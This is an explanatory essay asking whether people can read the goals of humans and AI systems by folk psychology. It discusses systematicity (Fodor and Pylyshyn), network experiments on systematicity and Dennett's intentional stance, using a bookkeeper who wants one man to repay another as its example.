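# Can People's and AI Systems' Goals Be Read Without Systematic Structure Underneath?

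## The argument from human mindreading to AI goals

People explain and predict what others do by attributing beliefs, desires, intentions and goals to them, without looking inside their heads. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Mary walks to the refrigerator, and the natural explanation is that she wanted orange juice and believed there was some inside. The same two attributions let us predict that she will probably turn round if someone tells her on the way that the juice is in the cellar. Philosophers call this everyday practice folk psychology. Psychologists mostly prefer "theory of mind", and "mindreading" is a common label for the skill itself.

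People also attribute thoughts and desires to animals and machines, as when they say that the dog wants a bone or that the chess program is thinking about its next move. Some of this is metaphor, but some of it seems to be meant literally, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) notes that a literal attribution can still be false. Whether the practice works on AI systems matters more than whether it works on chess programs, because some AI systems now act on people's behalf. One argument is that it should work, because human minds can be read even though they are not especially orderly inside.

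### Goals, wishes and intentions

The verb "want" covers several states of mind, and the differences between them matter for predicting what will happen next. These states share what philosophers call a direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world and is false if it doesn't, whereas the world is supposed to match a desire, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains. Ordinary speakers distinguish fairly sharply between two of these states, desires and intentions, and *The Distinction between Desire and Intention* (Malle and Knobe, 2001) investigates how they do so.

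Desires and intentions differ partly in their content. A person can desire anything, including world peace, but can intend only their own actions. In a sample from a press database, the content of the verbs "intend", "plan" and "decide" referred back to the agent in 98 per cent of cases, compared with 63 per cent for "want", "wish" and "hope". Malle and Knobe also gave 109 students sentences with the verb missing. When the speaker in the sentence insisted that "you" be back by midnight, 94 per cent of the students chose a verb of desire. When Malle and Knobe removed "you", so that the speaker was the one coming home, 82 per cent chose a verb of intention.

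People also treat desires as inputs to reasoning and intentions as its conclusions. When a man's large gift to charity followed from his wish to look generous, 97 per cent of students picked a verb of intention for the gift, compared with 43 per cent when he still lacked information about charities. The remaining difference is commitment, since someone can want to scream at the boss but have firmly decided not to.

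A goal is a state of affairs that an agent tends to bring about across changing circumstances, given what it believes. The term is broader than "intention", because the state of affairs can be something another person does. It is narrower than "wish", because someone can wish for something no action could bring about, such as never having been born.

The definition stays close to the most widely held philosophical theory of desire. According to that theory, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Without the mention of belief, a woman who stutters would count as wanting to stutter, because she is disposed to. But adding belief doesn't rule out every such case. The philosopher Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will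 produce a double fault and who, out of nerves, becomes disposed to serve that way, though she doesn't want to double-fault. The phrase "across changing circumstances" seems to help with this case. If a coach corrected her serve, a player whose goal was to double-fault would look for another way to do it, while the nervous player would be relieved.

To attribute a goal is to conclude from behaviour, speech or other evidence that an agent has that particular goal. People disagree about how much such a conclusion commits us to. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn thought that states representing goals help cause what people do. No such state helps cause what a river does, so they thought it was wrong to say that a river wants to reach the sea, even though it gets there by many routes and around many obstacles. On this view, attributing a goal is partly a claim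 about what is inside the agent, even when all the evidence is external.

### Who repays whom

Suppose Ben and Carl have lent each other money over the years, and a bookkeeper, who might be a person or a program, keeps their accounts. The bookkeeper wants Ben to repay Carl. If Ben changes banks, the bookkeeper finds the new details. If Ben forgets, the bookkeeper reminds him. Once the bookkeeper believes Carl has the money, these efforts stop. This fits the definition of a goal, because the bookkeeper's actions change with circumstances and beliefs while the outcome they aim at stays the same.

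Suppose a second bookkeeper wants Carl to repay Ben. This goal involves the same two men and the same relation, but with their roles swapped. Both bookkeepers will look up old loans, telephone both men and press for a settlement, so an observer who saw only this could not tell which bookkeeper had which goal. A reminder addressed to Ben would be better evidence of whom the bookkeeper wants to pay, but it would not be conclusive. A bookkeeper who only wants the lender repaid might misremember who lent to whom and send the reminder to the wrong man.

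A goal of this kind is relational, meaning that its content depends on who stands in which relation to whom. In Malle and Knobe's terms, the bookkeeper can want the repayment but cannot strictly intend it, since paying is up to Ben. The bookkeeper can intend at most to get Ben to pay. Relational goals are a hard test of mindreading because a reading can be nearly right and still be useless. An observer who knows that the bookkeeper cares about a debt between Ben and Carl, but has the direction wrong, will expect Carl to pay Ben.

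### Systematicity

It is hard to imagine someone who could want Ben to repay Carl but could not even think of Carl repaying Ben. In the standard example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn built an influential argument on this observation in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), where their own pair was John and "the girl". They called the phenomenon systematicity. A mind is systematic if the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think its rearrangements.

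Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrated systematicity by imagining someone who learns English by memorising an enormous phrase book. Such a learner could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Nobody knows their native language this way, and Fodor and Pylyshyn held that nobody's mind is a collection of unrelated thoughts either. They expected the same of animals, though they granted that this was an empirical bet. For example, they expected that an animal able to learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle could also learn the reverse.

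The claim covers only how words and concepts can be arranged. People acquire vocabulary piecemeal, so a speaker can know the word "cat" without knowing what to call a deciduous conifer. Similarly, a bookkeeper who has never heard of Carl has no thoughts about Carl to rearrange.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued from the systematicity of thought to its structure. If the thought that John loves Mary is an inner representation with separate parts for John, for loving and for Mary, then anyone who can have that thought already has all the materials for the thought that Mary loves John. If each thought is instead a single symbol with no parts, then the ability to have the first gives no reason to expect the second, any more than understanding "rabbit" gives a reason to expect that someone understands "tree". People who can have one of these thoughts can also have the other, and only the first account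 predicts this. The argument leads to the language of thought, the hypothesis that thinking operates on inner symbols combined by grammar-like rules.

*The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (Porot and Mandelbaum, 2025) lists six features that a language of thought typically has. One of them, role-filler independence, bears directly on relational goals. It means that the symbol for Abdel stays the same whether Abdel drove Louise or Louise drove Abdel. A bookkeeper whose mind had this feature would have one symbol for Ben and could use it for him as payer or as payee. Without the feature, the bookkeeper might have one unit for Ben-as-payer and another for Ben-as-payee, no more connected to each other than to a unit for something unrelated.

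Behavioural systematicity is systematicity in what a system can do, whatever goes on inside it, while representational systematicity is systematicity in the inner states themselves, which then consist of reusable parts. A phrase book that happens to contain both sentences about the cats can handle both, even though the two entries share nothing inside it. For that pair of sentences, it has behavioural but not representational systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred representational from behavioural systematicity because they saw no other explanation, and much of the later disagreement is about whether there is one.

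### Neural networks and language models

Fodor and Pylyshyn directed their argument against neural networks as models of the mind. A neural network is a computational system made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds the products, and passes a result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, over millions or billions of examples, until the network's outputs score well, without a programmer writing rules for the task.

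A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to act as an assistant or agent. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes how this works. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). After "To be or not to", the word "be" should get the highest probability. To produce a whole passage, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The first stage of training, pretraining, uses an enormous body of text and code and produces a model that continues passages well but follows instructions poorly. Posttraining then turns it into an assistant by adjusting the weights further, using sample conversations and people's rankings of different answers. An AI agent, in the current sense, is typically a language model joined to other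 software, such as databases and tools, and the bookkeeper could be one with access to a bank account.

This design has no built-in symbol for Ben or slot for whoever pays. Information about Ben lies in patterns of activity across many units, and any reusable parts of those patterns must have come from training. This is why some people suspect that AI systems of this kind have less internal structure than a language of thought would require. The same feature makes these systems interesting to anyone who doubts that people have a language of thought, since people may then be in a similar position.

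### The argument in six steps

The case for reading AI systems as people read one another runs as follows.

1. People reliably read one another's goals.
2. Human thought is only partly systematic.
3. So reliable goal reading does not need systematic structure.
4. AI systems have similarly weak structure.
5. So people can reliably read the goals of AI systems in the same way.
6. That reliability is good enough for deciding what to trust AI systems with.

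The argument is appealing because a colleague of the human bookkeeper can work out in a morning that she wants Ben to pay Carl, without a theory of how her thoughts fit together. If this method works on her, it is reasonable to ask why it would fail on the program working alongside her. However, each step of the argument can be challenged.

A critic can object to step 1 that predicting people is different from reading their goals. When John expects Betty to stop at a red light, he may be reasoning from her desire to be safe and her belief that stopping is safest, or he may just know that most drivers stop at red lights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Hutto suspects that people usually predict in the second way.

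People will object to step 2 if they agree with Fodor and Pylyshyn that the capacity to rearrange thoughts is thoroughly systematic and that apparent gaps in it come from limits on memory or attention.

The inference at step 3 fails if the systematic part of human thought is also the part that makes goals readable. There is also a more fundamental disagreement about what beliefs and desires are. Realists about inner states take a belief or desire to be a distinct inner state that carries its content and causes behaviour, and they will say that good predictions do not prove that anyone has found such a state. Interpretationists reply that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict or make sense of its behaviour, which is the idea behind the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance".

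A critic of step 4 can challenge the word "similarly". Two systems may both fall short of full systematicity, but in quite different places. Millière and Buckner describe the findings on how language models recombine familiar elements as nuanced and still disputed.

Step 5 assumes that whatever else makes people readable, such as shared needs or a shared upbringing, is either present in AI systems or unnecessary. The critic's strongest evidence is probably that a language model's answers can shift with the wording of the prompt, which Millière and Buckner report as a challenge to the idea that these models have stable beliefs.

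As for step 6, a system can do well on familiar tasks for reasons that don't apply to unfamiliar ones. Friends forgive each other for some misreadings, but the same rate of misreading may be too high for a program that moves other people's money.

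## How systematic human thought is, and how neural networks compare

The case for reading AI systems the way people read one another rests on the claims that human thought is only partly systematic (step 2) and that AI systems have similarly weak structure (step 4). Fodor and Pylyshyn disagreed with the first claim. They thought that systematicity pervades human thought and most animal thought, and that neural networks give no reason to expect it.

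### The argument of 1988

Fodor and Pylyshyn began with productivity, the capacity to think and say indefinitely many different things. People understand only a finite number of sentences in a lifetime, but they seem able to understand any of an unlimited number, much as someone who can add can add any two numbers. A finite brain could do this by building longer thoughts from shorter ones, using rules that can be applied again to their own results, whereas a fixed list of thoughts would run out.

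It is doubtful whether people really have an unlimited capacity. The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who championed neural network models, pointed to the sentence "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which almost no one can understand. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with the linguists' distinction between competence, what a person knows, and performance, what the person manages on a given occasion. People often do better with hard sentences when they have more time or a pencil and paper, so the obstacle seems to be memory rather than knowledge of the language. But this reply still relies on an idealisation, and Fodor and Pylyshyn preferred to rest their case on systematicity, which doesn't need one. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and they explained this by saying that the two thoughts share the same parts. They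 didn't believe it could be an accident, because nobody has a "punctate" mind, consisting of, say, seventy-four unrelated thoughts.

One reply is that a network could contain a unit for each of the two thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed, but asked what would ensure that every network had both units, since a network with only one is just as possible.

Another reply is to give the network units for people in roles, such as Ben-as-payer and Carl-as-payee. This works for one debt but fails for two. Suppose the bookkeeper wants Ben to repay Carl and Dana to repay Eve. Her active units are Ben-as-payer, Dana-as-payer, Carl-as-payee and Eve-as-payee. The same units would be active if she wanted Ben to repay Eve and Dana to repay Carl. To tell the two apart, the network would need a unit for Ben-as-payer-of-Carl and another for every other combination. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this would take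 roughly as many units as a natural language has sentences.

They made a parallel argument about reasoning, which they called inferential coherence. Someone who hears that John and Mary went to the store can conclude that John went. It would be very strange if they could draw this conclusion when the sentence listed two people or four, but not when it listed three. If the mind recognises the form these sentences share, one operation handles them all. A network with a separate unit for each sentence could fail on any subset of them, including only those that list three people.

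Fodor and Pylyshyn thought their argument for structured thoughts was close to a proof, but thoughts with parts do not guarantee systematicity either. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, retell an argument by the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, who described a machine whose program lets it write "John loves Mary" but forbids "Mary loves John", although both sentences use the same symbols. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, accept that such machines are possible but point out that someone has to add the prohibition. Without it, a system that can arrange the symbols one way can also arrange them the other way. That seems right, and it makes the argument a comparison of explanations. Structured thoughts make systematicity the normal case and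 gaps the exception, while unstructured ones do the reverse.

McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* presents the challenge to neural networks as a dilemma. If networks cannot explain systematicity, they are inadequate as a theory of the mind, and if they explain it by implementing a language of thought, they are no alternative to one. This dilemma matters more to rival theorists than to someone who has to work out a bookkeeping program's goals, because a network that had developed a language of thought would help that person whichever theory it supported.

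### Evans's Generality Constraint

The philosopher Gareth Evans reached a similar idea in a different way. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), he observed that thoughts share elements. The thought that John is happy has one element in common with the thought that Harry is happy and another with the thought that John is sad. His Generality Constraint holds that a person who can think that *a* is *F* must also have the concepts needed to think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* that the person has a conception of. Each thought belongs to two series, one of thoughts about the same thing and one of thoughts about the same property.

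Fodor and Pylyshyn offered systematicity as a fact about minds that needs explaining. Evans meant his principle as a constraint on theories of human thought, according to *Varieties of the generality constraint*, and later philosophers have used it in other ways. The difference affects step 2. If nothing counts as a thought unless it meets the constraint, nobody could discover an unsystematic thought. But Kent Johnson (2004) remarks in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought* that such a stipulation only moves the question from whether thought is systematic to whether humans have thoughts.

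The constraint also seems to demand too much. It implies that anyone who can think about Caesar and about prime numbers can think that Caesar is a prime number, and it is unclear whether anyone can. Evans restricted his principle to avoid requiring such odd combinations. Some philosophers hold that "Caesar is a prime number" is nonsense, so there is no thought to have. Others hold that it expresses a false thought, because we can draw conclusions from it (that Caesar is a number, for instance) and because people readily find a meaning in lines like "Life's but a walking shadow". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* notes that "The number two isn't blue" sounds as odd as "The number two is blue". This is a difficulty for the view that such sentences are just false, since the denial of an ordinary falsehood is an ordinary truth, though true sentences can also sound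 odd.

Whichever side is right, the odd combinations do little to weaken the claim that thought is systematic. They come from putting something into a role that doesn't suit it. Ben and Carl both suit the roles of payer and payee, and nobody finds it hard to think of either one repaying the other.

### Words that do not swap freely

Johnson's own objection is that even language, the supposed model of a systematic ability, is not systematic. If words of the same kind could replace each other, any sentence with one transitive verb should stay grammatical when another is substituted. But English allows "John stowed his gear" and not "John put his gear", while it allows "John put his gear down" and not "John stowed his gear down". We can say "drench the flowers with water" but not "drench water onto the flowers", and "throw water onto the flowers" but not "throw the flowers with water". "Alice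 showed Martha the book" is grammatical but "Alice described Martha the book" is not, apparently because most verbs that allow this construction are stressed on their first syllable.

A defender can reply that these verbs belong to different, finer categories, and that language is systematic within each. Johnson tests this reply on "boil", "eat" and "cook". Mary can boil, eat or cook the meat. The meat can boil or cook, but it can't eat. Mary can eat or cook, but she can't boil (or not in the relevant sense). Putting each verb in its own category would fit these facts, but it wouldn't explain why "cook" behaves like "boil" in one respect and like "eat" in another. Two overlapping categories explain both, and linguists have a use for those categories. A deeper problem is that splitting categories until all the words in each one behave alike makes language systematic by definition, which leaves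 nothing for a theory of the mind to explain.

This is a good argument against the claim that language is systematic without qualification, but it casts much less doubt on the swap that relational goals depend on. Johnson has further examples with nouns, adjectives, pronouns and words such as "each" and "every", but they mostly concern which words fit which constructions. None of them gives a reason to doubt that someone who understands "Ben repaid Carl" understands "Carl repaid Ben". He comes closest when he observes that pronouns change form when they change places, so that "he loves her" becomes "she loves him". A gap in English is also not always a gap in thought. A listener who hears "John put his gear" knows roughly what the speaker has in mind, and Johnson notes that ungrammatical sentences can have clear meanings.

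Johnson therefore argues separately against the systematicity of thought. He finds only two reasons given for believing in it: that thought resembles language, and that it is intuitively obvious. The first fails if language isn't systematic, and the second is weak because people found the systematicity of language obvious too. If there is a language of thought, it may have restrictions as unexpected as those of English. Johnson also says he can visualize a small black box inside a large glass sphere, but not the large sphere inside the small box. This shows that we can't always picture two objects with their positions swapped. But we can presumably still think that the sphere is inside the box, if only to judge that it wouldn't fit, so the example seems to be better evidence about picturing than about thinking.

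### Animals, card puzzles and the limits of performance

Dennett doubted that systematicity extends to animals. He argued that we readily say some animals think a lion wants to eat them, but we have no reason to suppose that the same animals could think that they want to eat the lion. Fodor and Pylyshyn had allowed for some exceptions. An animal may react to the shape of a predator or the song of its own species as an unanalysed whole, and they thought it reasonable to doubt that the animal's representation has parts in those cases. They expected such cases to be rare and to have a special ecological explanation. Dennett's example suggests that the exceptions may be more common than Fodor and Pylyshyn expected, at least for thoughts about what matters most to the animal.

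Human reasoning also varies with its subject matter, which inferential coherence would not lead us to expect. In a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see four cards and must decide which to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most choose wrongly. When the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, and the cards show drinks and ages, most choose correctly, even though this rule appears to have the same form, "if P then Q".

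Defenders of systematicity usually answer that such failures are errors of performance. Someone who stumbles over an unfamiliar rule may still know what "if" means. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that a person might respond differently to two sentences of the same form because one mentions Bill and they had an unpleasant experience with someone of that name. Defenders can also argue that the card rules only look alike, since one describes the cards and the other imposes an obligation on drinkers.

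However, the reply has to be justified case by case, or it would excuse any gap. It works well where people can close the gap with more time or a pencil, as with long sentences. It doesn't work for "put" and "stow", because no amount of time makes "John put his gear" good English. There the restriction is part of what speakers know. Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded something like this when they allowed that it is uncertain exactly how systematic natural languages are. They pointed to idioms, where knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" is little help. So step 2 is true if it means that human abilities have some gaps, but nothing here suggests that adults have gaps in understanding who did what to whom.

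### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

So far the evidence for and against step 2 has come from what people and animals say, understand or work out. This is evidence about behavioural systematicity, but the conclusion at step 3 is about inner structure. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, argue that research on neural networks has often confused the two by citing a challenge about representations and then testing only behaviour.

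Systematic behavior and systematic internal structure can each occur without obvious signs of the other. A phrase book that happens to be complete gives systematic results even though it is only a list, and Goodale and Mascarenhas note that a plain list is probably the most efficient design for a language of only four sentences. A young child may know that a hidden toy still exists but not look for it because they are distracted or uninterested, so failing the test doesn't prove that the child lacks the knowledge.

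A test can also measure the wrong thing. Psychologists used to show animals a pair of matching shapes and ask them to pick another matching pair, a task thought to require a grasp of the relation "same". Vegner and colleagues recount that some animals were later found to solve it by responding to how much variety a set of items contained. They conclude that systematic behaviour is evidence of systematic representations only if the task cannot be done another way, and that even then researchers should look inside the system to check.

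Vegner and colleagues judge how demanding a test is using a scale that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A system is weakly systematic if it can handle new combinations of familiar words, provided each word has already appeared in the same grammatical position. It is quasi-systematic if it can also do this inside embedded clauses. It is strongly systematic if it can handle a word in a position where it has never encountered that word. A bookkeeping program that had seen Carl's name only as a payee would need strong systematicity to understand that Carl must pay. Vegner and colleagues find that many popular tests require only the weaker kinds of systematicity.

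Applied to people, the distinction splits step 2 into two claims. The behavioural claim is that people cannot say or infer some things even though they can say or infer closely related ones. This is well supported and fairly modest. The representational claim is that human inner states only partly consist of reusable parts. Step 3 depends on this second claim, but the gaps in behaviour are weak evidence for it. A mind with thoroughly structured thoughts could still show every gap described above, because of limited memory, the quirks of English or the oddness of calling Caesar a number.

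### Lake and Baroni's experiment

In 2023 the cognitive scientists Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in *Nature* that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge with a neural network. They invented small languages in which some words stand for coloured discs and others are instructions. If "fep" means a red disc and "blicket" means "three times", then "fep blicket" means three red discs. Other instructions swap what stands on either side of them, or surround one disc with two copies of another. A person or network sees some examples and must then translate a new phrase. Crucially, one colour word appears in the examples only on its own, while the new phrase combines it with an instruction.

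People gave the answer that the rules require about 80 per cent of the time, without special training. Lake and Baroni trained their network, a transformer like those underlying today's language models, on 100,000 problems from languages of this kind, which used the same few words but changed their meanings. The network received each problem's examples and question together as one string, and its weights were fixed during the test. Lake and Baroni described one version as perfectly systematic. The version that performed best overall had also learned from people's responses. They suggested that children might become systematic in a similar way, through the many early tasks that require it. If so, this explanation would be a serious rival to the language of thought.

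Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had called perfectly systematic. They kept the examples from the original test and generated 100 new phrases to translate, trying each with every pairing of words and colours. The network translated 51 phrases correctly under every pairing, 25 under none, and the other 24 under only some. It could translate one phrase that used the same colour word in three places, but often failed when a different colour word replaced the first. Its success on the altered phrase also depended on which colour the new word stood for. With the examples in a fixed order, it was right 62 per cent of the time for green and 16 per cent for yellow.

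The network did even worse with rules slightly outside its training. All the practice rules produced between two and eight discs, and the network could not learn a rule that repeated a disc nine times or one that returned a single disc unchanged. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rules that produced four discs, it could not reliably apply a rule that repeated a disc four times, although it had practised with three and five.

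Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, had already questioned how new the test problems were. Words and colours aside, 179 of 200 problems in the validation set used a combination of rules from training, so the network could have succeeded partly by recognising patterns it had memorised. On its three worst problem sets, the network got between 41 and 54 per cent of the answers right. In the worst of these, it confused the word for "twice" with the word for "three times".

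One defence of the network is that people aren't perfect at the task either, and a model of human behaviour should make human mistakes. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that the challenge was always to explain why minds are systematic, not to imitate people's answers. They didn't test people on their new phrases, so the comparison is incomplete. But it is hard to believe that someone who understood "three times" and "five times" would be unable to learn "four times", or would have special trouble with yellow.

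### What this says about language models

Lake and Baroni's network was small and could do only one kind of task. In the same study, the language model GPT-4 scored 58 per cent. Models have become far more capable since 2023, so that score doesn't show how current ones would do. Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude that present-day networks of general design neither behave systematically nor explain systematicity. Their claim about explanation doesn't depend on how good the models are. Their claim about behaviour goes well beyond the evidence from a specialised network and one old score.

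A better score from a newer model would not by itself show that the model is systematic. Vegner and colleagues point out that strong systematicity is hard to test in large language models because outsiders don't know what was in the training text. A model that handles "Carl repaid Ben" may have been trained on text that uses both names in both roles thousands of times. Using invented names would remove part of the problem, but the model would still have been trained on many sentences about repayment.

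Studies of the inner workings of these models have had mixed results. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that sufficiently large models use "binding vectors", patterns of activity that link things that belong together in a text. This looks like the kind of mechanism that would keep two debts distinct. But, as Vegner and colleagues note, the subjects and objects of the sentences in that experiment could not change places, so it did not test the swap that matters here. They also describe a transformer that learned to give directions from records of taxi journeys in Manhattan. Its directions were excellent until it had to make a detour, and then they often failed, because the street map it had in effect learned contained roads that do not exist.

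None of this supports the word "similarly" in step 4. People have gaps with idioms, the grammar of particular verbs and unfamiliar puzzles. Lake and Baroni's network had gaps with the number four and the colour yellow, where no human observer would have thought to look. It is an open question where the gaps of current language models lie and whether they affect who is to pay whom, and the answers may well differ between models.

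### From "partly systematic" to "dispensable"

Even if step 2 were true in the sense the argument needs, step 3 would not follow. People who are deaf in one ear can follow a conversation, but this doesn't show that following a conversation takes no hearing. Likewise, human thought could be only partly systematic, and goals could still be readable entirely because of the systematic part. Most of the gaps critics have found are in areas where nobody is trying to read a goal. When a colleague works out that the bookkeeper wants Ben to repay Carl, and not the reverse, she relies on an ability in which no one has found a gap.

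Supporting step 3 would require showing that people read goals just as well where thought is not systematic. Dennett's animals may be an example. We can see that an antelope wants to get away from the lion, and predict which way it will run, without supposing that it could have the reverse thought. So systematicity does seem unnecessary for reading the goals of a creature that has a few fixed ones. The bookkeeper is a harder case for step 3. If she discovers that the records were wrong and that Carl had borrowed from Ben, her colleague will expect her to stop reminding Ben and write to Carl. That expectation is reasonable only if someone who can want Ben to repay Carl can also want Carl to repay Ben.

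## The intentional stance and patterns in behaviour

When the colleague expects the bookkeeper to stop reminding Ben and write to Carl, she is relying on something systematic about the bookkeeper. An interpretationist can agree and still defend step 3, the claim that reliable goal reading does not need systematic inner structure. On this view, the colleague is relying on a fact about what the bookkeeper would do. To want Carl to repay Ben is to behave in ways that are best predicted by attributing that want, whatever arrangement of parts produces the behaviour. Daniel Dennett gives the best-known defence of this view.

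### Three stances

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways someone playing against a chess computer could try to predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player would trace the effects of each keystroke through the circuits until the machine printed a reply. This would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, the player would assume that the machine works as its designers intended and follow the instructions in its program. Dennett thought the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their own programmers to predict this way. That left the intentional stance. The player works out the best move for someone who wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and expects the computer to make it. The choice of stance is practical, so one person might take the intentional stance when playing the machine, the design stance when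 improving its program and the physical stance when it won't switch on.

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) broke the intentional stance into steps. First, we decide to treat the thing as a rational agent. Next, we work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and then what it ought to want. Finally, we predict that it will do whatever furthers those wants in light of those beliefs.

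The rule for beliefs is to attribute to an agent belief in every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. We hold people to this rule quite strictly. Hardly anyone would accept "I didn't know the gun was loaded" from someone who had watched it being loaded. A false belief needs a special explanation, which will mostly consist of true beliefs. For example, someone may believe a falsehood because they correctly believe that Jones said it and that Jones is usually right. For desires, we start by attributing desires for things such as survival, food and comfort, then add desires for whatever the agent thinks is a good means to those things. Strange or harmful desires also need a special explanation.

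We can apply this procedure to the bookkeeper. She has read the ledger, which shows that Ben borrowed from Carl, so she believes that he did. Her job is to settle the accounts, so she wants Ben to repay Carl. We can predict that she will write to Ben, and that if the letter comes back she will look for his new address. If she writes to Carl instead, we will first guess that she misread an entry. The same reasoning works for a bookkeeping program that has access to the ledger and instructions to settle debts. In both cases, we reason without referring to neurons, weights or inner symbols.

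What the bookkeeper says will also help, since language lets us attribute much more specific desires. Nobody could tell from silent behaviour that a diner wants a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. But Dennett warns that words can make a desire look more exact than it was. Someone who orders baked beans has no number in mind, and would be surprised if the waiter asked how many. Similarly, if the bookkeeper says she wants Ben to pay Carl by Friday, this is excellent evidence about who is to pay whom, but she may not have cared about Friday until someone asked her for a date.

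### The lectern and the Martians

Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". This seems to count too many things as believers. We can correctly predict that a lectern will stay put by treating it as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there.

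Dennett replies that we learn nothing about the lectern this way. We already knew it would stay where it was, and we chose a belief and a desire that would predict this. With people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance lets us make predictions we have no other practical way of making.

One objection to this reply is that the difference lies only in our ignorance. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict everything people do from physics alone, as an engineer can predict a thermostat. If we count as believers only because human observers need a shortcut, then we would not be believers to the Martians.

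Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They can predict exactly how his fingers will move and his vocal cords vibrate. But the effect on the market would have been about the same if he had used any of countless other movements, or if someone else had placed the order. Unless the Martians see this, they don't understand what happened. Similarly, the bookkeeper can remind Ben by letter, by telephone or in person. These actions have little in common physically, but all are ways of getting him to pay Carl.

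Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human, who overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone telling her husband to pick up some wine on his way home with his boss. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. To reach the same prediction, the Martian has to calculate, among much else, how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision. The human's success would look like magic to it. Dennett admits that a Martian who competes with a human is already treating the human as someone with beliefs and a wish to win. This is a flaw in the story, but the stockbroker example doesn't depend on the contest.

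What is inside an agent still matters. A simple thermostat can "believe" that the room is too cold, but the same device could control the water level in a tank, so there is little reason to say that its states are about temperature. Dennett imagines improving it so that it can see people shivering, work out that it is probably cold if it is in Winnipeg in December, and shop around for fuel. Each addition makes the device's insides more complicated and leaves fewer other jobs it could do. Similarly, a program that prints a reminder whenever one number exceeds another could manage a warehouse as easily as a debt, but a bookkeeper who follows up Ben's excuses and corrects the ledger could not be doing anything else. Rich behaviour therefore requires insides that are complex and well connected to the world, but this is a weaker requirement than having a symbol for Ben that stays the same whether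 he pays or is paid.

### What the stance predicts well and badly

Dennett says that the intentional stance works on people almost all the time. He supports this with examples he chose because nobody would dispute them, and he offers no measurements. We might be very confident that a certain politician will side with the unions against his party, but we can't predict the exact words of his speech. We might know that a trader won't buy utility shares today, but not which shares she will buy. In chess, the stance usually narrows a much larger number of legal moves to about half a dozen worth considering.

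The intentional stance fails to predict details because beliefs and desires determine what someone is trying to achieve but leave open many ways of achieving it. Dennett sees this as a strength, because leaving the details open lets us predict several steps ahead. If the US secretary of state announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB, we could predict that the president would consult the cabinet and suspend him, that journalists would report it, and that readers would write letters to the editor. Nobody could derive any of this from physics or biology.

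The intentional stance also gives no clear result when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs. A strong realist would say that these people have particular beliefs, which the stance can't identify. Dennett thinks there may be no fact about exactly what they believe.

### When a pattern is real

If beliefs and goals are patterns in behaviour, it matters whether the patterns are really there. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are well defined and useful to physicists even though nobody could find one by cutting open a ball. He contrasts them with the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which is equally well defined but useless.

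His test of whether a pattern is real comes from the mathematics of randomness. Gregory Chaitin defined a series as random if the shortest way to specify it is to list every item. A series contains a pattern if a shorter description exists, whether or not anyone has found it.

Dennett illustrates this with six pictures, which he calls frames. Each has ten rows of ninety dots, and a program printed them all by the same rule: ten black dots, ten white dots, ten black, and so on. The rule alone would produce five black bars, a pattern he names "bar code", but the program also got some dots wrong at random. Listing every dot in a frame takes 900 bits, one per dot. A frame can also be described by giving the rule and then the exceptions.

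It takes about ten bits to pick out one dot among 900, so naming the nine or so wrong dots in the cleanest frame takes about 90 bits. With 10 per cent of the dots wrong, naming them all would take 900 bits, which saves nothing. But more efficient codes exist. If a share *p* of the dots is wrong, according to information theory, encoding the exceptions takes on average at least −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits per dot.

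| Frame | Share of dots wrong | Bits to name each wrong dot | Fewest bits for the exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 90 | 73 |
| B | 10% | 900 | 422 |
| A and C | 25% | 2,250 | 730 |
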